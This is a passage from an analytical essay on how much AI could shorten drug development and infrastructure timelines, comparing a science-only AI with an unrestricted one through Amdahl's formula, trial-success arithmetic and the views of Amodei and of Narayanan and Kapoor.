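A higher success rate can shorten the wait for a treatment when researchers have to learn from one failure before they try again. Suppose a failed drug takes six years and a successful one takes ten. At a 10 per cent success rate, researchers should expect nine failures before a success, for a total of 64 years. At 20 per cent, they should expect four failures and a wait of 34 years. But if companies test many drugs at once, the first success arrives after about ten years at either rate, and the higher rate mainly raises the chance of having a success at all. With ten drugs, that chance rises from 65 to 89 per cent.

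Early results suggest that AI might bring the overall rate close to this doubling, but with a catch. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that almost 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 per cent historically. About 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, the same as before. Suppose phase 1 success rises from 52 to 90 per cent, while 40 per cent of drugs still pass phase 2, 57.8 per cent pass phase 3 and regulators approve 90 per cent of those that remain:

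| | Phase 1 success of 52% | Phase 1 success of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 10.8% | 18.7% |
| Drugs entering phase 1 for each approval | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Drugs entering phase 2 for each approval | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Drugs entering phase 3 for each approval | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Companies would need far fewer phase 1 trials per approved drug, but just as many phase 2 and phase 3 trials, which need more patients and money. To double the number of new medicines, they would still have to run twice as many of these later trials. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also notes that the phase 1 gain is disputed, because most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

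Many drugs fail in phase 2 because they don't work, a biological problem that a science-only AI seems well suited to address. This could be its largest contribution to medicine, but Amdahl's formula would not show it.

### What an AI that models people could add

An unrestricted AI could do everything a science-only AI can and also work on the human-facing tasks. Experiments show that language models can help with some of these tasks, though they mostly save working time.

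In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain gave their opinions on a political question, and the AI drafted statements that the whole group might support. It chose between drafts by predicting how each person would rank them, which requires the kind of human model that a science-only AI lacks. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and nobody had land or money at stake. Supporting a statement is a much smaller commitment than signing an agreement to have a pylon in your field.

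The same year, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health tested TrialGPT, which compares patients' records with the entry requirements of clinical trials. It was right about whether a patient met a given requirement about 87 per cent of the time, and it cut the time people spent screening patients by about 43 per cent. Much of this task is medical, so a science-only AI could probably do it if hospitals supplied diagnoses and test results as structured data. It would have more trouble with a doctor's hurried notes, and someone would still have to ask each patient to take part.

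For public comments, tools such as CommentNEPA speed up the sorting but not the comment period.

These experiments do not measure elapsed time, so the cost of banning human models has to be a rough estimate. For the middle drug case, suppose an unrestricted AI adds the following savings:

| Extra saving | Years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 0.9 | Medable's estimate of 109 to 119 days applies to each of three trials |
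| Gaps between trials | 0.8 | The AI halves a total of about 20 months |
| Agreement to pay | 0.4 | Better preparation cuts the wait by a quarter |
| Uptake | 0 to 2 | At best, a typical drug spreads as fast as the quickest quarter do now |

The science-only AI would cut the drug's total time from 21.5 years to 19.5. The unrestricted AI would cut it to 17.4 years, or to 15.4 if it also sped up uptake. The drug would therefore take about two to four years longer under the ban than with the unrestricted AI, which would save two to three times as much time as the science-only AI.

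The recruitment figure comes from a vendor, and the savings in payment and uptake are guesses. The assumption about gaps has better support. According to IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, the gaps fell from 32 months in 2022 to 17 in 2024. The median development time fell by 13 months over the same period, from 10 years to 8.9. The two figures may not cover the same drugs, but they suggest that companies can save more than a year by making decisions sooner, and they show that companies don't need an unrestricted AI to do it.

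The ban could add more time to a power line project. Technical work took perhaps 38 of the 205 months between the start of SunZia's first review and full operation, and periods of mostly human-facing work took 88. Doing the technical work ten times as fast would have reduced the total to 171 months. An unrestricted AI might also have shortened the human-facing periods, for example by finding terms that reluctant landowners would accept. Cutting those periods by a quarter would have reduced the total further, to 149 months, and cutting them by half would have reduced it to 127.

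Neither AI could skip the decisions that people have to make. An ethics committee has to approve a trial, and each patient has to give informed consent before joining. A landowner has to agree to the line, unless the law lets the developer take the right to cross the land, which usually means going to court. A regulator has to take responsibility for approving a drug. An AI could explain the choice clearly and answer questions at any hour. But if it got quicker answers by finding the argument each person was least able to resist, asking for consent would have little point.

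The comparison also assumes that the company with a science-only AI uses no other AI. If the company used an ordinary language model for letters and comments, the ban would cause less delay. How much less would depend on how capable a language model people were willing to allow.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei's forecast is much more optimistic than these estimates. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can control laboratory robots, order materials and direct human staff.

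Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds back discovery more than a shortage of equipment does. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so thousands of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

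Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat some of them. But if a very effective drug takes about a year to test and approve, and needs only a few attempts, ten years is enough for that progress.

This forecast is more plausible than Amdahl's formula might suggest, because much of it concerns the number of discoveries and so does not require every project to become ten times as fast. It is weaker on the step from approval to use. Amodei writes that, unlike some other technologies, drugs generally reach patients once companies have developed them. Tendler and colleagues' sales data support this only in part, because many drugs become widely used but typically take about six years to do so. EFPIA also counted 49 per cent of the new medicines it tracked as unavailable to patients in Europe in 2025.

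If AI cut the time between choosing a molecule and approval from 14 years to two, and payment and uptake took as long as they do now, the total would fall from 21.5 years to 9.5, which is 2.3 times as fast. Payment and uptake would account for 7.5 of those 9.5 years. An exceptionally good drug would probably spread faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did. But a drug approved in the eighth year of Amodei's decade might still not reach most of its patients until well into the next decade.

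The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy. People need time to learn new tools, organisations need time to rearrange their work, and governments may need to change laws.

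The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that the parts of a job AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped them up. This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. By Amdahl's formula, speeding up such a part again saves little of the total time. Suppose a project once took 100 weeks, half of them spent on calculation. Ordinary computers made the calculation ten times as fast, which saved 45 weeks and cut the project to 55. If AI makes the calculation ten times as fast again, it saves only another 4.5 weeks.

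*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) overstates its disagreement with Amodei. It links to his essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, but he lists slow experiments, missing data, legal requirements and people's reluctance to change their habits as limits on what AI can do, and rejects the idea of an instant transformation. Kapoor and colleagues do expect AI to have large benefits, and they want researchers to ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by removing barriers to testing in simulation.

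They differ on whether greater intelligence alone can loosen these limits. Amodei assumes that it increasingly can, by inventing tests that replace animal studies, improving the trial system or helping to create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In Amdahl's formula, p would then grow as AI became more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that p stays small until people change their institutions, and that more capable AI does not make them do so. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with past trends, such as AI that improves itself.

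Neither assumption has had a fair test. Drug development was as slow in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, even though companies were using more AI. But a typical drug approved that year had entered trials around 2015, and much of its development came before modern language models existed. The Covid-19 vaccines show that regulators and companies can move very quickly, which supports Amodei's view that the limits can shift, but this happened in an emergency that made people willing to spend money and take risks. The bone density project fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because doctors had the measurement long before regulators accepted it in place of fractures.

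The forecast for a science-only AI should be closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's even if Amodei is right about AI in general. Such a system could make many of the discoveries Amodei describes. Finding the next gene-editing tool, for example, requires knowledge of bacteria and proteins. It could also design a laboratory test that predicts human liver damage better than an animal study. But it could not work out why a regulator was hesitating, or help redesign the approval process to suit the people who run it. Companies and regulators would have to change the process themselves, and until they did, the new test would run alongside the animal study.
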